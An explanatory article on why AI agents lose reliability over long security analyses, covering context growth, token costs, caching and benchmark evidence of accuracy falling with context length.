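# How AI agents lose reliability during long security analyses

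## What a long security analysis asks of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, sees the result, and chooses again until it treats the task as finished. Security teams and researchers give such agents work that can occupy a human specialist for hours or days, such as searching a program for flaws, testing a company's network with its permission, or finding out whether an alert came from a real attack. These jobs can take hundreds of actions. Each result is added to the text that the model must read before its next action, so a fact found in the first minutes may be followed by a very large amount of later output by the time the agent needs it. With so much text to read, agents often lose track of evidence, repeat searches, and report flaws that did not appear in their tools' output.

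Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. A model's context is all the text it receives for one step (instructions, history, tool results). The scaffold is the software around the model that runs the tools and decides what goes into the context.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, describes three calls to the model in a small hypothetical security audit. The scaffold first sends an instruction of about 20 tokens that asks for an audit of a code repository. The model can only write text, so it cannot open a file or run a program itself. It writes some reasoning and then a tool call, which is a structured request for the scaffold to run a command. This command lists the outside packages the project relies on and checks them for known vulnerabilities.

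The scaffold runs the command, gets 2,800 tokens of output and calls the model again. The context now holds the original instruction, followed by the model's reasoning and tool call, and then the new output. The model outputs another tool call, for a text search of the source code. The scaffold runs the search, appends 1,200 tokens of results and calls the model a third time. This time the model outputs a report without a tool call, so the loop ends.

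Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it returns an answer. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, find the same core loop in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used a single agent loop for both offensive and defensive security work and changed only the tools.

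The scaffold resends everything because the model retains nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless, meaning the caller always sends the full conversation, and OpenAI likewise treats each text-generation request as independent. When an agent seems to remember a file it opened an hour ago, the model is reading the file's text again in a context the scaffold has rebuilt. If the scaffold leaves the file out, the model takes its next step without the file's contents.

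OpenAI and Anthropic now offer to store conversations on their own servers, so that developers do not have to resend the old text. This does not give the model a memory, and the old text still takes up room in the context. OpenAI lets a developer point to an earlier response by its identifier, but still bills all the earlier input tokens as input. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, where a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request. Codex does not use server-side storage, according to Bolin, partly so that OpenAI can serve customers who do not allow it to retain their data.

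### Window, budget and usable context

People who discuss long agent runs often mix up the context window, the token budget, and the part of the context that a model uses reliably.

The context window limits how much a model can process in one step. OpenAI defines it as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, including input, output and any reasoning tokens. Windows of 200,000 tokens are common in the experiments on long runs, but they are no longer the largest. Anthropic announced windows of a million tokens for two models in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*.

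The token budget limits the whole run, and it can be many times larger than the window. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents up to 10 million tokens for each attempt at a task from TerminalBench, a set of command-line problems. The smallest window among their models was 200,000 tokens. Whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier history with a summary the model had written (developers call this compaction), and the run continued from the shorter text. The budget covered everything the model read and wrote, so a run whose calls averaged 80,000 tokens each would reach 10 million after 125 calls, without any call coming near the window.

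The ratio is even higher in security tests. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt within a fixed context window, again with the help of compaction. Total token use is therefore a poor measure of how much text the model had to read at any one moment. A better measure is peak context, the longest context that any single agent has to read during the task. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) records it separately from total consumption for this kind of agent.

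A claim that an agent "used 10 million tokens" is hard to interpret without knowing who counted them and how. The budget in Anthropic's documentation counts each token once, when it is new, and ignores the resent history. By that method, the three-call audit uses 19,000 tokens. An all-inclusive count like that of McFadyen and colleagues would give about 35,800, because the three calls send roughly 20,800 tokens of input and the model writes another 15,000. The count is already nearly double after three calls, and the gap grows quickly over hundreds. Anthropic's budget is also advisory, meaning that the model sees a countdown and uses it to pace its work but may exceed the budget, whereas the AISI team's figure is a cap.

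Tirmazi and colleagues define a model's effective context window as the length beyond which the quality of its reasoning falls further than the user can accept, and they say it is often well below the hard limit. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input got longer, even on simple tasks. Those models were from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, several releases ago, so the finding shows that the effect exists but not how large it is today. A developer can look up a model's context window and set a token budget, but has to measure the effective window, and a result for one model on one task may not apply to another.

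An agent that reaches the limit of its context window has to drop or summarise something, and an agent that exhausts a hard budget stops. Both leave an event in the logs that someone can notice. An agent that passes its effective window keeps working with worse judgement and leaves no such event.

### Three kinds of security work

Searching code for vulnerabilities is the most text-heavy of the three, and a demanding case is firmware, the built-in software of devices such as routers and cameras. One firmware image can contain hundreds or thousands of files, including compiled programs, scripts, settings and web pages, and a flaw often depends on several of them together. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps an agent has to follow to find a flaw in a device's web interface. The agent goes from a directory to a subdirectory, then to a configuration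 entry, a script and a function inside that script. It then traces the path by which outside input might reach an operation that runs system commands.

At the end of that chain, the agent has to know where the input came from and whether any code on the way checked it. Those facts come from much earlier steps, and without them the last function looks the same whether it is safe or dangerous. Zhang and colleagues write that a single agent inevitably forgets such early facts, especially the original source of the input, and so breaks its own chain of evidence. They are arguing for their own multi-agent system, so "inevitably" may be too strong, but the last step does depend on the early ones.

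An agent can check its result by running code on some targets more easily than on others. If it has source code that it can build, it can write an input that should trigger the flaw and see what the program does. This is harder with firmware, since much of it runs only on particular hardware. The workflow of Zhang and colleagues relies on inspecting files, and its evidence consists of file paths, code excerpts and chains of function calls. Someone still has to read these and decide whether they support the finding.

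In an authorised penetration test, the owner of a system lets testers attack it to find its weaknesses before hostile attackers do. AISI had several frontier models attack its own staging environment, which has defences like those of its live systems, and every model found problems worth patching. For longer tests, the institute uses a simulated corporate network named The Last Ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

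The agent must remember a map of the machines it has seen, the access it has gained and where that access works, and which attempts have failed. Access gained on an early machine may become useful only many steps later. The agent must also remember which systems the owner agreed to include. Forgetting which systems are permitted is more serious than forgetting a failed attempt, which wastes tokens, because the agent could enter systems whose owner never consented.

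Claims in a penetration test are unusually easy to check because the agent can try them and see whether the access works. The exercises' scoring relies on such checks. McFadyen and colleagues draw on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text, and score The Last Ones by 32 milestones. AISI observes that additional computing helps agents most where they can check their own work, such as when testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak. Although a successful attempt proves that a weakness exists, a failed one does not rule it out, because the agent may have gone about it the wrong way.

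An agent investigating an alert works backward from a trace to its cause. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes a service in which agents investigate the company's security alerts. Complex cases take hundreds of model calls and produce megabytes of output. One alert was for the loading of a kernel module, which is code that becomes part of the operating system's core. The cause was a developer installing a package on a development machine.

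To reach that conclusion, the agents had to remember and combine facts from several places. The machine was a personal development environment, where users have full administrator rights by design. The package installation had begun 47 seconds before the alert. The detection rule had matched the letters "kmod" in a script's file path, but the commands that ran only looked up dependencies between modules. Without the detail about the development machine, a process with administrator rights that touches kernel tools looks much more suspicious.

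An agent has to establish what happened from records because it can't rerun the original event. An investigator could install the same package on a spare machine and see whether the rule fires, but that would only explain the alert, not establish what happened on the original machine. A search of the records can also come back empty for reasons unrelated to the event. In the Slack case, one agent failed to find the parent process because it had searched under the wrong field name. The final timeline received a confidence score of 0.83 but still listed the login and the command that had started the installation as missing from the records.

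### The two demands of reliability

A reliable agent has to find what is there, and it has to report nothing that is not. Statisticians measure the two separately:

- Recall = real problems reported ÷ real problems present
- Precision = real problems reported ÷ all problems reported

To be useful, an agent must find real vulnerabilities without raising false alarms. Either is easy alone, since an agent can miss nothing by flagging every function in a program, or avoid false alarms by never reporting anything. Most published results give better evidence about one of these abilities than the other.

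Zhang and colleagues' firmware system identified 1,802 vulnerabilities with a precision of 71%, so nearly three in ten of its reports were wrong. It also raised about 5.6 times as many alerts per image as simpler agent designs. Its recall is harder to measure because nobody knows how many flaws a real firmware image contains. Zhang and colleagues instead compare it with the best existing tools and report that it found about 1.5 times as many vulnerabilities.

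The score in a capture-the-flag exercise is quite a good measure of how well an agent finds vulnerabilities, because the designers know what there is to find. But a run counts as a success once the agent has the flag, even if it made false claims along the way. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the agent would write a trustworthy report on a system whose vulnerabilities are unknown.

Slack has a large body of data on the second demand for alerts. A reviewing agent there scored 170,000 findings by other agents against the evidence they cited, and slightly over a quarter fell below its threshold for "plausible". The lowest class, findings with no evidence or misread evidence, made up 15.4%. The reviewer is itself a language model, so these figures only estimate the error rate. Some of these findings are hallucinations, which are statements presented as fact that the agent's evidence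 does not support. False positive is the broader term for any reported vulnerability or attack that is not real, whatever caused the mistake.

Judging by the kernel-module alert, an agent does not have to be less thorough to be more cautious. The agents correctly concluded that no attack had taken place, and they could do so only because they still had the facts about the machine, the installation and the rule. They would have needed much the same facts to recognise a real intrusion.

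## Why the context grows so quickly

When an agent makes twice as many tool calls, its final context is about twice as long, but the agent processes about four times as much text in total because the scaffold resends the history at every step.

### The arithmetic of resending

Suppose the first request to the model holds s tokens of instructions, and each step then adds d tokens (the model's reasoning, its tool call and the result). If the scaffold keeps everything:

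- Context at request n = s + (n − 1)d
- Total input over n requests = ns + dn(n − 1)/2

The second formula is the sum of the first over all n requests. The model receives the instructions n times, which gives ns. It receives the text from the first step n − 1 times, the text from the second n − 2 times, and so on, down to the text from step n − 1, which it receives once. The counts for the steps add up to n(n − 1)/2.

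With 10,000 tokens of instructions and 4,000 tokens added per step, the totals look like this:

| Request | Context (tokens) | Total input so far (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 46,000 | 280,000 |
| 25 | 106,000 | 1,450,000 |
| 50 | 206,000 | 5,400,000 |
| 100 | 406,000 | 20,800,000 |

A 200,000-token window overflows at request 49, when the context reaches 202,000 tokens. A real run would overflow slightly earlier because the window must also hold the model's reply. If the window were large enough for request 50, the model would have processed 5.4 million input tokens in total by that request. Only 206,000 of those would be new rather than repeated from earlier requests, so the model would have processed each token about 26 times on average.

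A larger window delays the overflow, but the model processes far more input before it happens. In the example, a million-token window lasts for 248 requests instead of 48. By then, the total input is about 125 million tokens, compared with 5 million for the smaller window, or about 25 times as much input for a window five times as large.

*Agentic Context Management* (2026) derives the same quadratic growth for ordinary conversations and compares it with a system that keeps the context to a fixed size, where total input grows only in proportion to the number of turns. With 500 tokens per turn and a limit of 4,000 tokens, resending everything takes about 6 times as many input tokens as the fixed-size system after 100 turns and 13 times as many after 200. This is a strong argument for shortening the history, although the calculation does not account for the information the agent loses.

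The formulas assume that every step adds the same amount, but real steps are much less even. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used over a thousand times as many tokens as a chat about code, mostly because of their input. When the team followed one run request by request, the cost of rereading the history rose steadily, with sharp peaks whenever the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote a script. They call the growth of input "exponential", but if the steps are of similar size on average, the total grows only with the square of their number.

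A large result also adds more tokens to the total if it arrives early. In a 50-request run, a 20,000-token file that the agent opens at step 5 is sent to the model 45 times, which adds 900,000 tokens. The same file opened at step 45 would add 100,000. This is a problem for code analysis, because an agent has to read a lot before it can do much else.

### What caching changes

Model providers can make the repeated text cheaper with prompt caching. They store their computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. This suits an agent's history well because the scaffold only adds new text at the end. Bolin explains that OpenAI designed Codex so that each prompt begins with the whole previous prompt. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), a study of agents that use caching incorrectly, caching can cut the price of repeated input to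 roughly a tenth.

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the price of a million tokens on Claude Opus 5 as $5 for ordinary input, $6.25 for writing to the cache, and $0.50 for reading from it. At those prices, the input for the whole 50-request example would cost $27 without caching and about $3.90 with it, provided that every request found the earlier text in the cache. Some newer models have a bigger discount, with reads from the cache costing 5% of the normal input price on Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.1.

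Bolin writes that cache hits make the model's computation linear instead of quadratic. The bill still grows quadratically, because the provider charges for every cached token at every request. Caching cuts the quadratic term to a tenth of its former size, but in the example that term already makes up two thirds of the $3.90. Bai and colleagues found that with Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest item in every phase of the work, in both tokens and dollars, even though Anthropic charges 50 times as much for an output token of that model as for a cached one.

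The savings from caching depend on what the agent repeats. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) tested caching on agents that answered research questions by searching the web. Caching cut costs by 41% to 80%, depending on the model. Most of the saving came from caching a 10,000-token block of instructions, and caching the conversation as well made little difference. Caching the conversation would probably matter more in a long security run. In the 50-request example, the instructions account for only 500,000 of the 5.4 million input tokens, so a scaffold that cached only the instructions would miss most of the possible saving.

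The discount is also easy to lose. Bolin describes a bug that made Codex list the available tools in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses. Anthropic's cache expires by default five minutes after the start of the last request that used it, and some security tools take longer than that to run. If a ten-minute scan ran before request 48 in the example, the input for that request would cost about $1.24 instead of 12 cents. Developers can pay more for a cache that lasts an hour.

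Removing old text can also break the match. When a scaffold clears an old tool result, Satish and colleagues count everything from that point onward as new input. The next request may therefore cost more than it would have with the full history, even though the context is shorter.

Cached text still occupies the context window, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, and Anthropic states that the model's response is the same with or without caching. An agent with 180,000 tokens of cached history therefore has as much difficulty finding an early fact as one with the same history uncached.

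### What fills the context in security work

Part of the context is there before the agent looks at its target. Codex's first request contains general instructions, a description of each tool, the rules for its restricted working environment, and any instructions from the user. The tool descriptions include those of outside services the user has connected. The model receives all these descriptions again with every request, whether or not it uses the tools.

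The model's own reasoning also takes up room. Anthropic's interface keeps reasoning from earlier steps in the context by default on newer models, but removes reasoning from previous exchanges on older ones. Codex also sends earlier reasoning back to the model, in encrypted form. An agent that can see why it rejected an idea has less reason to try it again, but long reasoning before each tool call lengthens the context even when the tools return little.

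Tool results are usually the least predictable part of the context. Tirmazi and colleagues work through a hypothetical Codex session in which the user asks for a fix to one error in one file. The agent reads the file, changes it and runs the project's tests. That is only the third tool call, but the test output alone pushes the context over the limit.

Security tools can be at least as verbose. Lu and Chen (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, gave agents a debugger, which pauses a program so that the agent can inspect its memory, and a tracer, which records the program's requests to the operating system. Other tools turned compiled programs into readable machine instructions, and one agent also had a command for decompiling them into approximate source code. A tracer's output grows for as long as the program runs, and it is of little use unless the agent can find the few lines that matter.

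Logs cause the same problem in alert investigations. In the kernel-module case described earlier, one of Slack's agents ran a query that retrieved 6,046 events. If each event took 50 tokens, a scaffold that put them all into the history would add about 300,000 tokens in a single step, more than a 200,000-token window can hold.

Agents also fill their context with text they have already read. Bai and colleagues compared runs on the same problem and found that agents repeated many more views and edits of the same files in the more expensive runs. For the models with the highest costs, about half of all file actions were repeats. Each repeated view adds another copy of the text to the history, and the scaffold then resends both copies. The comparison does not show that rereading caused the high costs, since an agent stuck for some other reason may also reread its files.

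### Where 200 vulnerability searches spent their tokens

Lu and Chen measured how security agents divide their tokens among activities. They used CyberGym, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities in open-source C and C++ programs. An agent has to produce an input that makes a vulnerable version of the program crash. In this study, the agent received the source code, brief guidance on the input format, and the point where outside input enters the program, but no description of the flaw. It had two hours per task.

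The study covered four agents: Codex, OpenCode, Cybench and EnIGMA. Each agent attempted the same ten tasks five times, once with no additions and once with each of four methods meant to make agents more efficient, for a total of 200 runs. Codex used GPT-5.5, and the other three used DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The runs consumed 776.6 million tokens, an average of 3.9 million each. Averages for the 20 combinations of agent and setting ranged from about 1.0 million to 14.5 million tokens per task. The 32,924 requests averaged about 24,000 tokens each, far below the average of 108,000 in the 50-request example. Some agents dropped or compressed their history, so the average does not measure how fast an unshortened context would have grown. It does suggest that 4,000 tokens per step is a heavy workload.

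Lu and Chen labelled each request by its purpose. Finding and understanding code took 43.1% of the tokens, and reasoning about a possible vulnerability and how to trigger it took another 17.3%. These figures include the history that the scaffold resent with each request, so the 43.1% was not all newly read code. A short search late in a run can use more tokens than reading a long file at the start, because more history is sent with it.

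The line between the two activities is also hard to draw. A text search counts as finding code if the agent uses it to locate a file, but as vulnerability reasoning if the agent uses it to test a suspicion. Automatic rules initially put the share for finding code at 55.8% and the share for vulnerability reasoning at 4.8%. Lu and Chen then had an AI model review the labels, found that the rules had misclassified many searches that tested a suspicion, and changed 9.5% of all labels. People who later checked a random sample of 200 requests agreed with the final label for 94% of them. The combined share barely changed, from 60.6% to 60.4%, so it is much more reliable than the split between the two activities.

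The order reverses for where the 67 unsuccessful runs got stuck. Lu and Chen gave each run one unit of weight and divided it equally among the obstacles they could see in its record. Vulnerability reasoning received 40.3% of the total weight, and finding and understanding code received 28.4%. Problems with tool calls and with writing the test input together received 9%. One author assigned all the weights without a second reader, and Lu and Chen say the weights describe where the agents got stuck, not why they failed.

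In 38 of the 67 failed runs, there was no sign that the agent ever received a result from testing a candidate input. Those agents used their whole run, and often a great many tokens, without finding out whether any of their ideas worked. When the agent can run the program, testing ideas is the main advantage over only reading the code, and these agents didn't benefit from it.

The widest differences appeared between scaffolds. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and no added methods, OpenCode succeeded on all ten tasks for a total of $8.58, while EnIGMA succeeded on five for $21.06 and Cybench on five for $49.34. Success here means any crash of the vulnerable version, even from a different flaw. On a stricter test, which also required that the input not crash the repaired version, OpenCode passed eight tasks, EnIGMA five and Cybench three.

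Ten tasks with one run each are too few for precise comparisons. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same coding problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, so Cybench's nearly sixfold cost is probably not just chance. Cost also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Later in their paper, while testing their own tool, Lu and Chen ran the unaided Codex on 20 other CyberGym tasks. The average cost was $6.63 per task, compared with $2.14 for the same model on the first ten.

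Lu and Chen suspect that truncation explains some of the difference between scaffolds. Cybench and EnIGMA make room by dropping earlier history, which may force the agent to repeat analysis. This would also explain why agents with a limited context can cost so much. Each request is shorter, but the agent may need many more of them, and dropping text from the start of the history can prevent the provider from reusing its cache.

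However, the scaffolds differ in other ways. OpenCode rejects a badly formed tool call before running it, while Cybench extracts its commands from the model's free text. Failed runs can also continue until the two-hour limit, so part of the extra cost may result from failure. Lu and Chen did not isolate the effect of truncation, which would require running the same scaffold on the same tasks with and without it.

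## How accuracy falls as the context lengthens

Context rot is the fall in a model's accuracy as its context lengthens, even when the context still fits in the window. It is easy to confuse with the effect of truncation. Suppose a tool result at step 5 shows that a function checks its input, but the agent reports the function as unsafe at step 60. If the scaffold had dropped the result by then, the model no longer had the information. If the result was still in the context, the model failed to use it. The final report looks the same in both cases, so a developer can only tell them apart by checking what the scaffold sent at step 60. A larger window would prevent only the first failure, by keeping the result in the context.

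The term "context rot" spread with Chroma's July 2025 report. In *P6*, Hamel (2025) credits Kelly Hong, who co-wrote the report, with coining it. Chroma has a commercial interest in the result, as Greyling points out in *LLM Context Rot*. Its software helps developers select a few relevant passages for a model, and that software is worth more if models handle long inputs badly. But Chroma published its code, so others can repeat the tests.

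### Adding text without changing the question

Longer inputs usually come with harder tasks, so Chroma kept the question the same and changed only the amount of text around the answer. In the main experiment, the researchers hid one sentence (the "needle") among essays or scientific papers and asked a question that only this sentence answered. They wrote eight needles for each question, some much closer in meaning to the question than others, and tested each needle at 11 positions and 8 input lengths.

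With short inputs, the better models answered well even when the needle matched the question only loosely. As the input grew, their accuracy fell faster on loose matches than on close ones. The needles and questions had not changed, so the extra text must have caused the fall. Loose matches are probably common in vulnerability searches. For example, an agent checking whether anything limits the size of a field may need to find a line of code that contains neither "limit" nor "size".

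The researchers also added distractors, sentences that resemble the answer but are wrong. One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one distractor gave the best advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew larger as the input got longer. Claude models tended to respond that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. In a security analysis, an agent would miss a real flaw if it gave up and report a false one if it answered from a distractor.

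Another of Chroma's tests used 306 questions about long chat histories. The models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 incorrectly answered that the full history did not give the dates of two events. The short version also removes the need to search for the evidence, so the gap reflects the difficulty of searching as well as the effect of length. An agent with a long history has to search it at every step.

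### How attention could cause the fall

Chroma did not explain why accuracy falls. The usual explanation starts with attention, the calculation by which a model combines information from different parts of its context. Before it produces a token, the model gives each earlier token a score for how relevant it appears. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

- Weight of one token = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

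Because the weights have a fixed total, every additional token takes some weight away from the others. Suppose one relevant token scores 8 points above N other tokens, which all have the same score. The relevant token's weight is then e^8 ÷ (e^8 + N), where e^8 is about 2,981. Even though its score stays the same, its weight falls from about 0.75 with 1,000 other tokens to 0.23 with 10,000 and 0.03 with 100,000.

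Distractors do more damage than ordinary text because they score nearly as high as the evidence. For example, if a context holds one relevant token and 1,000 ordinary ones, adding four distractors that score one point below the relevant token cuts its weight from 0.75 to 0.36 and gives the distractors a combined weight of 0.52. Adding 4,000 ordinary tokens instead would do slightly less harm, leaving the relevant token with 0.37. Security work probably involves many distractors, such as an older copy of a configuration file, a second function with almost the same name, or log entries from a neighbouring machine.

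Real models may not follow this calculation. A model has many layers, and each layer runs several attention calculations (called heads) in parallel. One head can concentrate on matching names while others spread their attention widely. Early layers can copy information from the relevant token to later positions, which gives later layers more than one place to find it. The model may also repeat the fact in its written reasoning, which puts a fresh copy near the end of the context.

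Training can also change the scores. To keep its weight at 0.75 among 100,000 other tokens, the relevant token would need a score of 12.6 instead of 8. Teaching a model to separate relevant from irrelevant text more sharply could therefore offset a hundredfold increase in length.

Chroma also found that all 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text than when they kept the original order. The calculation does not predict this difference, because it only counts tokens and both versions have the same length. Chroma suggests that the structure of a text affects how attention works on it, but has no definite explanation.

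A model may also use information less well in some parts of its context than in others. Greyling summarises a 2023 study, known for the phrase "lost in the middle", in which models did best when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of the input. This would be inconvenient for an agent, because its instructions are at the beginning, its latest result is at the end, and most of its evidence is in between.

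The later tests only partly support a position effect. Chroma found no notable difference among the 11 needle positions. In another Chroma test, models had to copy a long series of repeated words containing one odd word. They placed the odd word correctly most often when it was near the beginning. Position seems to matter for some tasks and models, so a developer can't assume that moving a fact to the top of the context will solve the problem.

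### One kernel flaw in two excerpts

A May 2025 test on real code shows a similar fall. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan describes a flaw he had found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The code could keep using memory after releasing it. He gave the code to o3, a newly released OpenAI model, to see whether it would find the same flaw.

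Heelan first gave the model about 3,300 lines of code (27,000 tokens), made up of the code that handles one type of request, the functions it calls, and the code that sets up and closes connections. He then gave it the code for all request types, about 12,000 lines (100,000 tokens). He ran each version 100 times. Each run was a single call to the model without tools, so there were no earlier steps to introduce errors.

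The model found the known flaw in 8 of 100 runs with the smaller excerpt and in 1 of 100 with the larger one. If the true rate were the same for both, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 3.5% of the time. The drop is therefore probably real, but one success with the larger excerpt is too few to establish that the rate fell eightfold.

Heelan's other counts for the smaller excerpt do not quite add up. His 8 successes, 66 runs in which the model found no bug, and 28 false positives total 102. He describes the 28 as reports and the 66 as runs, so some runs may have produced more than one report, or he may have miscounted. Either way, false reports outnumbered correct ones by more than three to one, even though the excerpt was smaller and the model had been told to prefer no report over a false one.

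The two versions differed in content as well as length. The larger excerpt contained more code that could have flaws of its own, and in one run the model reported a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about, in the logoff code he had added for the larger test. If only the known flaw counts, that run is a failure, although it produced the experiment's most valuable finding.

A team searching a large program has to weigh accuracy against coverage. At Heelan's rates, the model would read about 340,000 tokens each time it found the known flaw in the smaller excerpt, and about 10 million in the larger one. But the larger excerpt covers every type of request. To search the same code with small excerpts, the team would need a separate set of runs for each type, and it could miss flaws that are visible only when the model sees two parts of the code together.

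### Dense logs and long conversations

An agent's context is mostly a log of its own actions and their results, unlike an essay or a source file. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such logs, generated from a guessing game. A program plays by fixed rules, searching for items with certain attributes and guessing which item is hidden. After each wrong guess, the game reports which attributes match. The tested model then reads the finished log and answers a question about it. The model takes no actions, so the score measures only how well it reads the log.

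The logs came in two formats of about the same total length. In one, the search tool returned only the items that met all the conditions, so the log needed hundreds of short turns to reach its length. In the other, the tool returned a full list for each condition, which made fewer turns with much longer results. Some questions were about the game's feedback and others about the search results. Fang and colleagues also measured how many tokens a model has to go through to find and assemble the evidence for one question. With logs of 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 scored as follows:

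| Log format | Question about | Tokens to go through | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few turns, long results | Game feedback | 536 | 68.2% |
| Many turns, short results | Game feedback | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Many turns, short results | Search results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Few turns, long results | Search results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy ranged from 25% to 68% although the total length was the same, so a developer can't predict accuracy from context length alone. Accuracy fell as questions required evidence from more of the text. The table doesn't prove that the spread of the evidence causes the errors, because it has only four averages from one model, and questions about feedback may be easier for other reasons.

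The effect of long tool results depended on where the answer was. When it was in the game's feedback, the model did better with a few large blocks of irrelevant search results than with hundreds of short turns, but the large blocks made answers in the search results themselves harder to find. A security agent often needs something inside a large block, such as one line of a decompiled program or one event among the 6,046 that Slack's agent retrieved. A narrower query would give the agent less text to search.

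Fang and colleagues also replaced all the names in the game with codes such as "Item_84", so that models could not draw on what they already knew. When asked to work out the hidden item from the whole log, GPT-4.1 had scored roughly 30% to 40% at shorter lengths with the real names, but nearly every model fell to almost zero with the codes. Compiled firmware often contains no meaningful function names, so an agent reading it may also lose much of the benefit of prior knowledge, although this experiment did not test code.

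### Agents with more material to read

In a real run, the agent also has to decide what to read and when to stop. Zeng, Huang and He (2026) tested this in *LOCA-bench* with 15 office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. Each task's instructions stayed the same while the material grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with more courses, emails and irrelevant content. They measured the material by running scripted tool calls that collected everything an agent would need to read. They generated five versions of each task at each length, for 75 samples per length. A run succeeded only if the final state of the files and databases was correct.

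| Material to read (tokens) | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 96.0% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 78.7% |
| 16,000 | 84.0% | 70.7% | 57.3% | 80.0% |
| 32,000 | 84.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 61.3% |
| 64,000 | 65.3% | 52.0% | 36.0% | 45.3% |
| 96,000 | 45.3% | 44.0% | 32.0% | 16.0% |
| 128,000 | 34.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| 256,000 | 14.7% | 21.3% | 17.3% | 6.7% |

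With 75 samples, differences of a few points between neighbouring rows could be chance, but the overall falls are far too large to be. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score with little material, and its score fell the most. GPT-5.2 started 24 points lower but scored higher from 128,000 tokens on, so a ranking of models on short tasks may not hold for long ones.

Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell partly because its runs exceeded its 200,000-token context window, at which point the scaffold dropped the oldest text. Its runs already averaged 433,000 tokens at the 128,000-token setting, so truncation affected its score well before the last row. Zeng and colleagues observed that models with smaller windows had to call tools again to recover lost text.

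GPT-5.2's results are clearer evidence of context rot. Its context window was 400,000 tokens, and its runs at the 128,000-token setting averaged only 141,000 tokens, so truncation can explain little of its fall in accuracy from 72.0% to 38.7%.

Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 21.3% over the same range, even though its context window holds more than a million tokens. Its runs at the 128,000-token setting averaged 101,000 tokens, less than the material it was supposed to read. The comparison is rough because models count tokens differently, but it suggests that this model often stopped before reading all the material.

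Stopping early is one of four kinds of failure that Zeng and colleagues describe as rare in short runs. In one task, the agent had to find all products in a shop that met certain conditions. It fetched the first 100 products, found no match, and concluded that none existed, although the shop had more than 200 products. Across most models, the number of tool calls rose with the amount of material up to about 96,000 tokens and then levelled off, so agents read a smaller share of the material as it grew further. In an alert investigation, an agent that stopped early in this way would declare a machine clean after reading one page of its logs.

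Agents also forgot instructions. In one task, the agent was told to record its results in the format of an existing file and not to change the column names, but it never opened the file and made up its own names. A wrong column name does little harm, but an agent that forgets its instructions during a penetration test could attack systems that the owner has not agreed to have tested.

Some agents failed to combine evidence from several places. In the exam task, one agent used the course website and ignored the exam dates in the emails, so its schedule was incomplete.

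Other agents changed details they had already read correctly. One agent found that a machine's vibration reading at a certain time was 1.61, and later recorded it as 2.46. This kind of error is hard to notice because the agent's log contains the correct lookup. A security report with one wrong digit in an address or memory offset would look as well supported as a correct one.

LOCA-bench does not isolate the effect of context length. An agent with more material has to make more tool calls, and each call is another chance to make a mistake, so the number of steps could also explain the fall in accuracy. The tasks also become larger. A schedule with 40 exams has more entries to get wrong than one with five, and a single wrong entry fails the whole run.

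A study of web agents comes closer to separating the two. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, reports that the agents' success rates fell from 40% to 50% on short versions of a task to below 10% when the study's researchers placed the same task in a longer history. The relevant information was still in the context window. The agents failed mostly because they lost track of the original goal and got stuck in loops. These failures resemble the forgotten instructions in LOCA-bench more than a failed search for a fact.

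### Results on newer models

All the models in these experiments now have successors, and the best evidence on the newer models comes from a test called MRCR. The model receives a long conversation containing several nearly identical requests and has to reproduce the answer to a particular one, such as the third. The eight-needle version has eight such requests, so the model has to distinguish the right answer from seven similar ones.

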